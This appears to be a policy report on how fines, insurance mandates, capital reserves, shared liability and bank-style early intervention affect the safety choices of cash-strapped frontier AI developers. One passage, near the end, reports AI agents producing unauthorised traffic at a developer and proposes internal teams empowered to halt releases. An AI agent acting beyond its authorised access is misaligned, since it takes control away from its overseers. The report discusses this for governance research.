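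Even the EU's fines are modest for the leading developers. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI's annual revenue is about $40 billion, so the maximum EU fine of 3 per cent would be $1.2 billion. If the chance of a ruinous accident is 0.5 per cent, OpenAI's owners gain from rushing when it brings in more than about $6.3 billion. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the maximum EU fine would raise that threshold to $6.5 billion, while a $3 million penalty would raise it by less than $1 million.

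These calculations also assume that the regulator can fine a developer for skipping its tests. Under the state laws, it can do so only if the developer promised those tests in its own framework or misled people about them, so a company that promises less is harder to punish. The Illinois audit is similarly limited because the auditor checks whether the company followed the law's requirements, not whether its model is safe.

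The laws may still change developers' behaviour through effects other than fines. A published audit that criticises a developer could drive away customers or investors, and so reduce the value of the owners' stake by much more than $1 million. This would matter most to a company that needs new funding soon.

### What an exemption removes

An exemption spares weak developers the cost of a rule, but it also removes the constraint on them. In the earlier example of 100 developers, 19 were already hasty, and a fixed cost of 15 added one or two more. Exempting every developer with a stake below 205 would keep those one or two from becoming hasty but would not change the behaviour of the 19. If the law instead covered everyone and imposed a fine of 24, with 20 per cent detection, only about 11 would be hasty, and total expected harm would drop from 950 to roughly 570.

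Exempting small developers is easier to justify if they can't build dangerous models. That is roughly true today, when only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ training operations. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As training becomes cheaper, more of the companies above the computing threshold are likely to be below the revenue threshold.

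The revenue threshold also exempts some well-funded developers. A start-up that raises $1 billion and spends it all on training a model is exempt until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. It may release its first model, on which its survival depends, without a safety framework or an audit.

The state laws count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. xAI therefore qualifies as large through SpaceX, even if Grok earns little. A struggling start-up would probably qualify in the year after a large technology company bought it. Counting affiliates also prevents a developer from staying below the threshold by splitting its sales between sister companies.

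A sharp threshold may discourage growth. If the requirements apply above $500 million in revenue, a developer with $495 million that expects compliance to cost $6 million a year gains nothing from another $10 million of sales unless they add more than $6 million in profit before compliance costs. Few developers will stop growing for this reason, since most hope to pass $500 million by a wide margin, but a weak one with little prospect of rapid growth might.

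Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a characteristic of the company, such as its yearly spending on research or computing. Their approach would cover the start-up with $1 billion and no customers. It would also place the full cost on a company that has little money left after training its model, so how the charge is structured and how well the rules are enforced would matter more than they do under the present exemptions.

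### A weak standard that makes products less safe

A safety standard can also backfire when no company is short of money. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. The model maker first brings the system to a safety level of β₀. The specialist can then raise it to β₁. A safer product earns more revenue, which they share. Their profits are

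U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀² for the model maker, and

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)² for the specialist.

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the model maker's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Costs are quadratic because each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

In a simple case, r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the model maker raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

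Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the product's current safety level of 0.50, and places no duty on the model maker. The model maker knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 however safe the model it receives is, so it spends nothing on safety and its profit rises to 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work and earns only 0.0049, just enough to keep it in business, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

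The drop is larger under a weaker standard. If the regulator requires only 0.38, the model maker still does better by spending nothing, and safety falls by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the model maker would lose too much revenue by spending nothing, so it would go back to investing. A standard of 0.50 or higher cannot reduce safety, because the specialist has to reach at least the level the companies would have chosen without a standard.

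Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak standard on the specialist alone will backfire under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. They also find the effect in simulations where companies invest in performance as well as safety. Regulating both companies can correct it. In the simple case, if the model maker must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both gain because neither has to worry that the other will cut its spending.

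State rules on the use of AI in hiring, healthcare and insurance, which PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* describes as the states' main concern, could lead a large model maker to leave more of the safety work to the recruitment firm or hospital supplier that uses its system. The frontier laws avoid this problem because they place their duties on model makers.

The model does not include financial weakness, and neither company can secretly break the standard. But the result suggests how a rule could make a firm financially weak. The specialist's profit falls by 97 per cent, mostly because the model maker stops contributing to safety. A real company in that position would have much less franchise value to protect, and so more reason to risk a breach if it could hide one.

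## Capital reserves, compulsory insurance and shared liability

A fine deters a financially weak developer only if its owners have enough left to lose. Legislators could instead settle in advance who will pay for any harm, by requiring developers to keep money in reserve, buy insurance, or cover one another's unpaid damages. Each requirement would cost a weak developer money, so each could push it to rush. The result depends on whether the requirement also gives the owners more to lose or makes rushing more expensive.

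### Money in reserve

One idea is to copy the risk-based capital rules for banks. A developer would have to hold money in proportion to the risk that its models behave in ways nobody intended, which AI researchers call misalignment. In one version, the reserve is a share of a model's revenue: 1 to 3 per cent for a specialised model whose answers engineers can formally verify, 5 to 10 per cent for a general model that has passed outside testing, and 20 to 35 per cent or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify. At OpenAI's current revenue of about $40 billion a year, a reserve of 20 to 35 per cent would be $8 billion to $14 billion.

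The comparison with banks is loose, because a developer without debts would easily meet an ordinary capital requirement. The proposal amounts to a cash reserve, and its effect depends on where the cash comes from.

In the worked example (again in millions of dollars), the owners put in 20 of new money, which raised their stake in the weak firm to 218, after a carrying cost of 2, and kept them careful. If investors refuse to add money, the firm has to lock away 20 of the 40 it already has in cash. The owners would have lost that 20 in an accident anyway, so the reserve adds nothing to their stake. They still forgo the 2 in returns, and the firm has half as much cash to operate on. If the shortage delays its next product and costs it 10 in future profits, the stake falls to 188, and the owners choose haste.

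Cash locked in a reserve does have an advantage over an audit bill of the same size, because the money isn't spent. Victims can claim it, and managers can't gamble it on one last product. If the owners get it back when they close the company without having caused harm, they still have something to lose after the rest of the cash is gone.

A reserve works much better if its size depends on the developer's conduct. Suppose the regulator requires 50 of new money for a rushed release and nothing for a careful one. Rushing now costs the owners 5 in forgone returns, and an accident would cost them the 50 as well. Owners gain from rushing only if their stake is below 45, down from 190. A developer that can't raise the 50 can't lawfully rush. But this requires a measure of misalignment that developers can't manipulate, and nobody has one yet. A reserve based only on a model's capabilities would be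 the same whether or not the developer had tested the model.

### The dispute over minimum assets

Economists disagree about whether requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets makes financially weak ones more careful. Evans and Gilpatric, whose model includes failure from poor sales as well as from accidents, prefer such a requirement to compulsory insurance. They reason that financial distress causes the problem, so firms should hold more assets. Trout replies that they have confused having plenty of assets with facing one more constraint. If the law forbids a firm to operate below a certain level of assets, raising that level brings more firms close to closure.

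Consider a chemical plant with net assets of 20, and a rule that closes any plant whose assets fall below 15.

| | Net assets | Minimum | Loss that would close the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | none | 20 |
| Rule, and the owners add nothing | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Rule, and the owners add 15 | 35 | 15 | 20 |

Trout is right about the plant in the second row, because a small loss now closes it, and in Evans and Gilpatric's own model a firm that fears failing from poor sales spends less on care. In the third row, the plant is as far from closure as before and victims could collect up to 35, so Evans and Gilpatric are right there. Who is right therefore depends on whether the owners can raise new money, which a financially weak developer may be unable to do.

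A minimum asset requirement can also help by keeping firms out of a dangerous business, since a plant with assets of 10 could not open. Shavell (2005) analysed minimum assets and compulsory insurance as remedies for the judgment-proof problem. In Trout's reading of the theory, asset requirements may work better when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how much damage an accident does. AI developers have some control over both, since testing a model makes an accident less likely and being able to shut it down quickly limits the damage.

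The effect of a capital minimum also depends on when the regulator checks it. A start-up that raises $1 billion to train its first model has the most money just before training and the least just before release. It would easily meet the minimum before training, but the same minimum might force it to close just before release, when its owners are most tempted to hurry.

### What a premium does to the decision

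Owners of a judgment-proof firm have little reason to buy liability insurance, because it would cover damages they will never have to pay. This is why some proposals would make it compulsory. Trout explains that this could help even though it puts no more of the owners' assets at risk, because a premium that reflects the danger makes them pay for the expected harm in advance, in regular instalments.

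Suppose the weak developer has to buy cover of 100. An accident that causes harm of 1,000 would still bankrupt it, so the owners have as much to lose as before. An insurer that can see how the developer works will charge nothing for a careful release and 5 for a hasty one, because it expects to pay out 100 after 5 per cent of hasty releases. Real insurers would add something for their own costs. Haste then gains the owners 5 instead of 10, and the stake below which haste benefits them falls to 5 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 95.

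If the insurer can't tell the two kinds of release apart, it has to charge everyone the same premium. Suppose it guesses that three in five of its customers are hasty and sets the premium at 3. The developer then owes 3 whichever kind of release it chooses, as with a fixed compliance cost, and the threshold rises to 193.

| Insurance | Premium if careful | Premium if hasty | Haste pays for stakes below |
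|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 190 |
| Cover of 100, same price for all | 3 | 3 | 193 |
| Cover of 100, priced by conduct | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Cover of 200, priced by conduct | 0 | 10 | no stake |

With 100 developers whose stakes range evenly from 0 to 1,000, pricing insurance by conduct would cut the number of hasty developers from 19 to nine or ten, while the flat premium would hardly change that number. Also doubling the cover would remove the gain from haste. Unlike a fine, the conduct-based premium would deter even owners with almost nothing left to lose, because they have to pay it before the release.

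More insurance cover is harmful when the premium doesn't depend on how carefully the company acts. If the policy paid the full 1,000, the company would survive the accident, and its owners would keep their stake as long as customers stayed. Even the strong firm, with a stake of 1,000, would then gain 10 by rushing. Economists call this moral hazard: people take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

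Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help distressed firms even if insurers could observe care perfectly, partly because they think insurance delays the cost of an accident. Trout answers that it delays some of the cost and brings some forward, so that a large, uncertain loss becomes a small, certain one. He is unsure how this would affect a firm's fear of failure. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, insurance with a flat premium seems likely to weaken a firm's reason to take care in two ways. The premium makes failure from poor sales more likely, and the cover makes failure from an accident less likely. Trout's stronger reply is that, besides adjusting prices, insurers can inspect a firm, insist on particular precautions, or refuse to cover it.

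### Bonds for oil and gas wells

The best evidence on requiring financial guarantees from weak firms comes from the Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond or buy insurance. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it, because an unplugged well may pollute groundwater and leak methane. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. If the operator goes bankrupt before plugging the well, the state has to deal with it as an "orphan" well.

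The rule took effect in March 2002 and reached each operator when it next renewed its annual licence. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this change to study how the risk of paying for damage affected firms of different sizes. The state assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them, so he could compare similar firms that came under the rule at different times. The paper's online appendix gives the percentage of operators that left the industry each year, by size.

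| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

The rule raised the overall exit rate by 5 to 6 percentage points, and almost all of the increase came from small operators. Production by the smallest four-fifths of operators fell by about 5 per cent when the rule began to apply to them, with no comparable fall at renewal in the years before and after. Many leases changed hands around the renewal date.

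The rate of violations fell by about 23 per cent once operators faced the new cost. If the cost had made weak operators gamble, they should have broken more rules. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations of water protection rules fell at small drillers and barely changed at large ones. Part of the fall occurred because the worst drillers left.

The operators that closed are more informative, because owners who are about to leave the industry have the least reason to be careful. Departing operators left about 0.08 orphan wells per lease they had worked before the rule, and about 0.025 after it. The mix of departing firms may have changed, but there is no sign in these figures that the cost of the bond made failing firms more reckless.

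Unlike an audit requirement, the rule made operators or their insurers responsible for costs that operators could previously escape through bankruptcy, and it led insurers to charge more to drillers with poor safety records. However, the price also depended on whether a driller could afford to pay for environmental damage. That part of the price resembles the surcharge on undercapitalised banks in Calem and Rob's simulations, because a financially weak firm pays it however carefully it behaves. An operator that no insurer will accept may have to deposit the whole sum in cash, which probably helps explain why so many small operators left instead of improving.

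These businesses were also tiny. The smallest fifth had revenue of less than $27,000 a year, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million. For many of them, closing was a sensible response to a new cost. The founders of a start-up that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors may be much less willing to close.

Bonding did not solve the problem permanently. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* that the cost of dealing with the state's orphan wells has reached a record $202 million, because the wells are more numerous and deeper and the work has become more expensive. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states, and recommends that bond amounts vary with features such as a well's depth and its distance from groundwater.

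Firms can also pass liability to financially weaker firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to move to lower-revenue firms. The transferred wells still produce similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged. A large AI developer might similarly license a risky model to a small company that could never pay for the harm, unless the law held the original developer responsible.

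### Trout's mandate and the nuclear precedent

Insurers of oil wells can count the wells and estimate what each will cost to plug, but insurers of AI developers would have almost no past losses to learn from. Trout therefore expects an ordinary insurance mandate to achieve little. If a law made many companies buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and wait for claims to learn what to charge. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they own.

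He instead proposes a narrow mandate. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes, with at least $2 billion in cover. Insurers could not exclude disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure or the release of biological weapons. They would need a high credit rating, and captive insurers would not qualify.

After talking to insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and probably to refuse much more than $500 million. Governments would therefore have to press the industry into creating a single specialised insurer. Ideally the developers would own it as a mutual, which returns any surplus to its members. Otherwise the state could make existing insurers provide the cover jointly. Either way, the insurer would have no competitors to copy its safety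 research, and would have too much money at risk to wait for losses before acting.

If the price of 6 to 10 per cent also applied to $2 billion of cover, the annual premium would be $120 million to $200 million. OpenAI burns through that much cash in less than two days, but for a start-up that has raised $1 billion, it is 12 to 20 per cent of the money raised. A mutual should be cheaper, and Trout suggests that cover could grow with a developer's activity if the mandate included smaller companies. Even so, a financially weak developer at the frontier would face a large compliance cost, and whether that cost made it more careful would depend on how well the insurer could judge its conduct.

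Trout's main evidence that an insurer can do this comes from nuclear power. Few American utilities wanted to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers were reluctant to provide it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and promised government help with losses beyond it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends a similar system for AI. Developers would face strict liability up to a limit, and this liability would be exclusive, so nobody else in the supply chain could be sued.

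The insurers that jointly cover American reactors employ nuclear engineers, who inspect each plant and add a surcharge if it falls short. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the findings of government inspectors. The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of operating a reactor, whereas a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

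This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster, but weaker evidence that they made financially weak operators safer. Feinstein's finding that nuclear plants did not commit more violations as their credit ratings fell is consistent with insurers having that effect, but the plants also had federal inspectors and needed a licence to operate, which could also explain the finding. The engineers were also examining a technology that changed slowly, while AI developers release new models every few months.

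Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), drawing on the record of cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. According to Trout, they expect premiums to depend on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industries that use its products. Trout accepts that pricing would be crude but argues that it would still discourage developers from deploying risky systems so widely. He adds that insurers could make cover conditional on specific precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require two-factor authentication.

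The objection is serious for a weak developer. A premium based on size does not depend on how much testing the developer does, so it would raise the threshold for haste. A premium of 6 to 10 per cent on cover of 100 would raise it from 190 to between 196 and 200. Setting conditions on cover is more promising, because an insurer that refuses cover until it has seen the test results removes the option of skipping the tests. The insurer would then be doing a regulator's job and would need to know which tests matter.

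Premiums may also jump when developers can least afford it. Before the attacks of September 2001, insurers charged nothing extra for terrorism. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport afterwards paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. One developer's accident could similarly raise every other developer's premiums, and a careful but financially weak developer might have to choose between closing and taking a desperate risk.

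### When rivals pay for one another's accidents

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the other frontier developers should jointly pay the rest. He took the idea from the associations through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

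Developers would then have a reason to watch their weakest competitor. Suppose a developer's owners have a stake of only 20, and rushing would raise it to 28.5 on average, a gain of 8.5. If their release causes harm of 1,000, the company can pay at most 30 and the other developers owe the remaining 970. At a 5 per cent chance of an accident, the other developers would owe an average of 48.5, so they would rather pay the company 9 to finish its tests. A developer that could pay the whole 1,000 itself would cost them nothing, so they would have no financial reason to watch it.

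But ten equal competitors would each expect to lose just under 5, so none of them would spend 9 alone, and each would prefer the others to act. They would have to agree on a joint response, so Friedman suggests in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that competition law might exempt such agreements. He expects developers to share safety tools, arrange audits of one another or set up a mutual insurer. He notes that many of the largest American law firms insure themselves through mutuals although they compete for clients.

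Nuclear utilities that insure through their own mutual must join an industry body that inspects members' plants and shares good practice. Trout describes how this body once went to a utility's board with warnings that managers had ignored, which led to the dismissal of two senior executives. But AI developers have more to hide from one another than nuclear utilities did. A developer would be reluctant to let competitors inspect an unreleased model, and those competitors might use safety as an excuse to slow the developer down.

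A weak developer may also come to rely on the other developers. Friedman's main safeguard is that nobody else pays until the company responsible has exhausted its own means, so its owners still lose everything in a disaster. He considers making an exception for a company worth saving, perhaps because it is close to a breakthrough in safety. Suppose the other developers paid for any damages beyond the first 100. The owners of the weak firm with a stake of 200 would then lose only 100 in an accident. Rushing would leave them with 205 on average, so they would rush. Friedman suggests treating such help as a loan, which would restore some of the deterrent if the company survived long enough to repay it.

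Even with the safeguard, the weakest firm would have some power over its competitors. If they are willing to pay 9 to keep it careful, it has a reason to look as though it would be careless without the money. Investors and customers may also worry less about dealing with a reckless company once they know victims will be compensated. Friedman argues that any such recklessness would only make the firm's competitors watch it more closely, since they, not the public, would bear the cost. This is plausible if they can see what the firm is doing and can stop it.

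Shared liability could weaken a careful developer as well. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody else's disaster leaves it with a bill it can't pay. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, this risk would lower the value of its future profits from 160 to about 145 and its owners' stake from 200 to about 185, and the owners would choose haste. Under Friedman's formula, a small developer with little revenue would pay much less than a large one, so the real effect might be smaller.

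### Harm too large for any insurer

Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that somebody might use AI to spread a worse virus. American property and casualty insurers have a total of about $1.1 trillion in surplus funds to cover claims of every kind, according to Trout. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth around $2.75 trillion in November 2026, and would be worth far less after such a disaster.

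The proposals differ in how well they discourage haste when disasters are rarer and larger. Suppose haste carries a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Insurance cover of $2 billion, priced by conduct, would cost a hasty developer $10 million, which is all that it gains by rushing. If the disaster is ten times rarer and ten times larger, the same cover costs only $1 million. Owners with a stake below about $18 billion would then still gain by rushing, compared with $20 billion if they had no insurance. Under shared liability, the other developers would still expect to lose about $50 million from each hasty release, as long as they could pay $100 billion between them. The threat of losing a $50 million reserve would add almost no deterrence, because owners ignore very rare losses, as the banks do in Perotti and colleagues' model. The cost of holding the reserve would still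 discourage haste if only hasty developers had to bear it.

Trout's proposed limit on liability rests partly on a guess that developers would not take much more care if they faced claims far above $200 billion, though they might do less business. He thinks precautions against insurable catastrophes would also make larger ones less likely when both have the same causes. He suggests that the government insure the remaining harm and charge a premium based on the risk. Because nobody would be left to claim after human extinction, the premium for it would work as a tax on that risk.

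Such a tax does not depend on anybody's ability to pay damages. For a 0.05 per cent chance of $100 billion in harm, it would be $50 million, five times what the developer gains by rushing. But officials would have to recognise a rushed release and estimate the danger correctly. The government's figure for reactor accidents was one-fiftieth of the insurers'. If officials underestimated the danger by the same factor, the tax would fall to $1 million, and owners with a stake of up to about $18 billion would again gain by rushing.

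## Limits on conduct and early intervention in weak firms

Taxes, premiums and fines make rushing more expensive, but a developer can still pay them and rush. A regulator can instead check each model before release and block any that have been badly tested. A perfect check would stop hasty releases even when a developer's owners have nothing left to lose.

Real checks miss some hasty releases. Suppose a check stops half of them and sends those firms back to finish their tests. The table applies this check to the weak firm from the worked example, whose owners' stake is 185 after the compliance cost of 15 (again in millions of dollars).

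| Check before release | Average result if careful | Average result if hasty | Choice | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 185.25 | hasty | 5% |
| Stops half, and a blocked release costs nothing | 185 | 185.13 | hasty | 2.5% |
| Stops half, and a blocked release costs 1 | 185 | 184.63 | careful | none |

Without a penalty for a blocked release, the firm loses nothing by rushing, so it still rushes, but accidents halve. If the firm loses just 1 when a release is blocked, perhaps because customers hear about it, taking care becomes the better choice.

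The audit in the earlier example also halved the danger of a rushed release, but it made rushing more tempting. A blocked firm loses its head start too, so even without a penalty, only 20 or 21 of the 100 developers would rush, and total expected harm would fall from 950 to roughly 510.

Blocking a hasty release also requires a smaller penalty than fining the developer for it. If a regulator catches half of all hasty releases, it must fine owners with a stake of 20 at least 18 to deter them. A blocked release has to cost them only about 8.5, because they also miss out on the 10 they hoped to gain.

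But checks take time, and a developer that spends $10 million a month loses $20 million by waiting two months for approval, which is more than the audit bill in the example. A check can also block careful releases by mistake. If it blocked more than about 37 per cent of them, at a cost of 1 each, the weak firm would do better by rushing.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulation start before training. Developers would first have to notify the government of large training runs, and later might have to submit a structured argument that a run was safe, or even wait for approval, as with rocket launches. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favours approval for frontier AI, but warns that firms may not comply with its conditions. A developer that runs short of cash after approval could cut the monitoring it had promised, which gives regulators a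 reason to watch developers' finances as well as their models.

### Five zones for American banks

In December 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress passed a law requiring American bank regulators to intervene early in weak banks. Under its "prompt corrective action" rules, which took effect a year later, restrictions tighten automatically as a bank's capital falls. The Cleveland Fed's Economic Commentary (1992) explains that Congress wanted to force regulators to step in earlier and to close hopeless banks promptly.

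The table gives two of the original capital tests and the main restrictions in *12 USC 1831o*. A bank that fails any of the tests for a zone drops to a lower zone.

| Zone | Total capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, share of total assets | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
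| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to rebuild capital, limits on growth, approval for new lines of business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators must also act, for example by forcing a share sale, stopping risky activities or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | No separate test | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Closure or another approved remedy, generally within 90 days |

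After its loss of 4, the example bank from the start of the report had capital of 2.1 per cent of assets. A further loss of 0.1 would put it in the lowest zone while it could still repay its depositors. Closing it then would leave it little time to gamble at the insurer's expense.

Several of the rules deal directly with risk-shifting. Regulators must not accept a recovery plan that would appreciably increase the bank's risk. A company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 per cent of the bank's assets, which gives the company more to lose. Regulators can also treat a bank as one zone lower for unsafe conduct, even if its capital is adequate.

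Regulators can avoid the 90-day deadline by choosing another remedy and documenting why it is better, but they have to justify that choice again every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised after about nine months, they must close it unless it is solvent, its condition is improving, and senior officials certify that they do not expect it to fail.

### What weak banks did under the new rules

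Aggarwal and Jacques (1998), in *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, studied 2,552 American banks with assets of at least $100 million. They compared a 1991 baseline with 1992, when banks knew the prompt corrective action rules were coming, and 1993, when the rules applied. They published a journal article on the same subject in 2001, *The impact of FDICIA and prompt corrective action on bank capital*.

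With other factors held constant, banks in the three undercapitalised zones raised their risk-weighted share of assets by 3.7 percentage points more than well-capitalised banks in 1991. They cut it by 1.6 points more in 1992 and by 3.7 points more in 1993. They also rebuilt their capital faster than before. There was mostly no significant effect on bad loans, the study's other measure of risk, although in 1993 bad loans as a share of assets fell by 0.6 points more at undercapitalised banks.

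This evidence from rules aimed at the weakest banks counts against the claim that stricter rules make weak firms gamble. Those banks had a strong reason to avoid the restrictions, and regulators could stop many of the gambles the banks might have tried.

The rules probably do not explain all of the improvement. Bank profits were rising, and American Banker's *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant* credits the recovery with lifting most banks out of danger. The same law also introduced regular examinations and risk-based insurance premiums, as Federal Reserve History's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991* notes. The number of undercapitalised banks industry-wide fell from 388 at the end of 1991 to 48 two years later, but the total number of banks also fell by about 950, so some weak banks may have closed or merged instead of recovering. Because Aggarwal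 and Jacques put all three undercapitalised zones in one group, they could have missed gambling by the few banks closest to failure.

Critics also object that capital ratios give a late warning. A bank with reported capital of 6 may have made loans that will lose 5, but its ratio will not fall until the bank recognises the loss. Peek and Rosengren (1996) called their study of these triggers "Too Little, Too Late". *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) recommends using a ratio that accounts for bad loans to give an earlier warning.

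### When recapitalisation is costly and banks can cheat

In *Pillar 1 vs Pillar 2 under Risk Management*, Pelizzon and Schaefer (2005) model a bank that can move money between a safe and a risky asset several times between yearly audits. If the bank's capital is below a set level at an audit, its owners must add more or lose the bank.

If a bank's owners can add new capital at no extra cost, they always take as much risk as they can. They abandon the bank after a large loss, but after a small one they replace the lost capital and keep the bank, so the threat of losing its future profits no longer restrains them.

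Pelizzon and Schaefer then add a fixed cost each time the owners have to restore the bank's capital. They interpret it as a fine or as the compliance cost of closer supervision, and in their main example it is 1% of deposits. A bank whose capital is falling towards the intervention level now moves into the safe asset to avoid the cost. But if its capital falls below that level before the audit, the cost leads it to put everything into the risky asset and gamble for resurrection.

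A bank that can adjust its risk in this way fails less often than one that always takes the maximum risk. But its failures are larger, so it costs the deposit insurer more on average, which a regulator would miss by counting only failures.

The results also depend on how well regulators enforce the separate risk-based capital requirement. In one version, the bank obeys that requirement only on audit days. In the other, it can hide only its losses since the last audit. Early intervention reduces the insurer's expected cost in both. When evasion is heavy and the capital requirement is high, it also reduces closures and lets banks hold more risky assets. When evasion is light, it increases closures, because some owners would rather give up the bank than pay the fixed cost. For example, owners would pay 9.5 to restore the capital of a bank that would then be worth 10 to them, but not if they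 also had to pay a fee of 1.

If regulators could enforce the risk-based requirement continuously, they could move a failing bank into safe assets before it ran out of capital. This works only if losses build up gradually. A single AI release can cause a disaster even if the developer's accounts looked healthy the day before, so intervening when a company's finances weaken can't replace checking the model.

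### Measuring distress at an AI developer

A developer with no debts would pass any capital test, so the number of months its cash will last is a better warning sign. The developer in the report's opening example has enough cash for 12 months.

A regulator with access to bank statements can verify a developer's cash, but future spending is harder to predict. For OpenAI, $45 billion in cash would have lasted almost 22 months under its February forecast for 2026, but only 12 months under its later one. The regulator would also need to see contracts for computing power, since a developer may owe billions under them.

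Financial statements are a poor guide to how much the owners could lose. According to Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, the most valuable assets of a failed AI company may never appear on its balance sheet. Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that such a company's code and data may be mixed with parts it only licenses. A share price or a recent funding round gives a better estimate of the value of the owners' stake, but a private company may go a year or more between rounds.

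Using months of remaining cash to identify weak firms will also produce false alarms. A healthy start-up may let its cash run down because investors have already agreed to provide more, so the regulator would have to decide which funding promises to count.

### Powers that tighten as cash runs out

The following version of the bank zones uses invented thresholds.

| Cash left | What the regulator does |
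|---|---|
| 12 months or more | Checks each frontier model before release, as it does for every developer |
| 6 to 12 months | Requires monthly accounts and a funding plan that protects safety staff and testing |
| 3 to 6 months | Has to approve new frontier training runs and wider access for AI agents |
| Under 3 months | Places staff in the company and prepares to take control of its models |

In the opening example, the $20 million safety law would move the developer into the second row, so the law that weakens the company would also bring it under closer supervision.

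A regulator can easily see a public release. It can also detect most large training runs, because they need thousands of chips and usually a cloud supplier that keeps records. The regulator will find it much harder to tell whether staff tested a model properly or how the company uses unreleased models internally.

Even people inside a developer can miss warning signs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A developer with less than three months of cash could close in about the same amount of time.

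Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team inside each leading developer with the power to stop large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. They point out that bank supervisors have escalating powers and do not depend on the bank for their pay. The evaluators that AI developers have promised to admit have no power to stop anything. A pooled fund would pay the team. This matters most at a financially weak developer, which might otherwise dismiss its inspectors to save money.

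### What happens to the models if a developer fails

When a bank fails, a receiver can sell its loans and move its deposits to another bank. A failed AI developer leaves behind model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The staff who secure the weights may leave as soon as the company stops paying, and there may be no one left to monitor existing customers for misuse.

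Bankruptcy law aims mainly to repay creditors, who want the highest price for the developer's model weights. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that weights may be hard to classify legally and impossible to transfer without consent or regulatory clearance. A sale could therefore take months, and someone would have to guard the weights during that time.

A closure plan could name a custodian for the weights and set aside money to pay essential staff. If 20 people cost $500,000 each a year, keeping them for six months would take $5 million. The regulator can check that the money is in a separate account and rehearse the handover, but it can't be sure that nobody has kept another copy of the weights. If the developer has already published the weights, a closure plan can't retrieve them.

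The $5 million is another cost for a developer with little cash, so the developer should pay it while still financially healthy. As with a cash reserve, the owners could get the money back if they sold or closed the company safely.

### Two proposals for supervising AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Macro-prudential rules address risks that build up across a whole industry. Mehta's proposal covers the systems that developers use internally and would begin as a voluntary trial.

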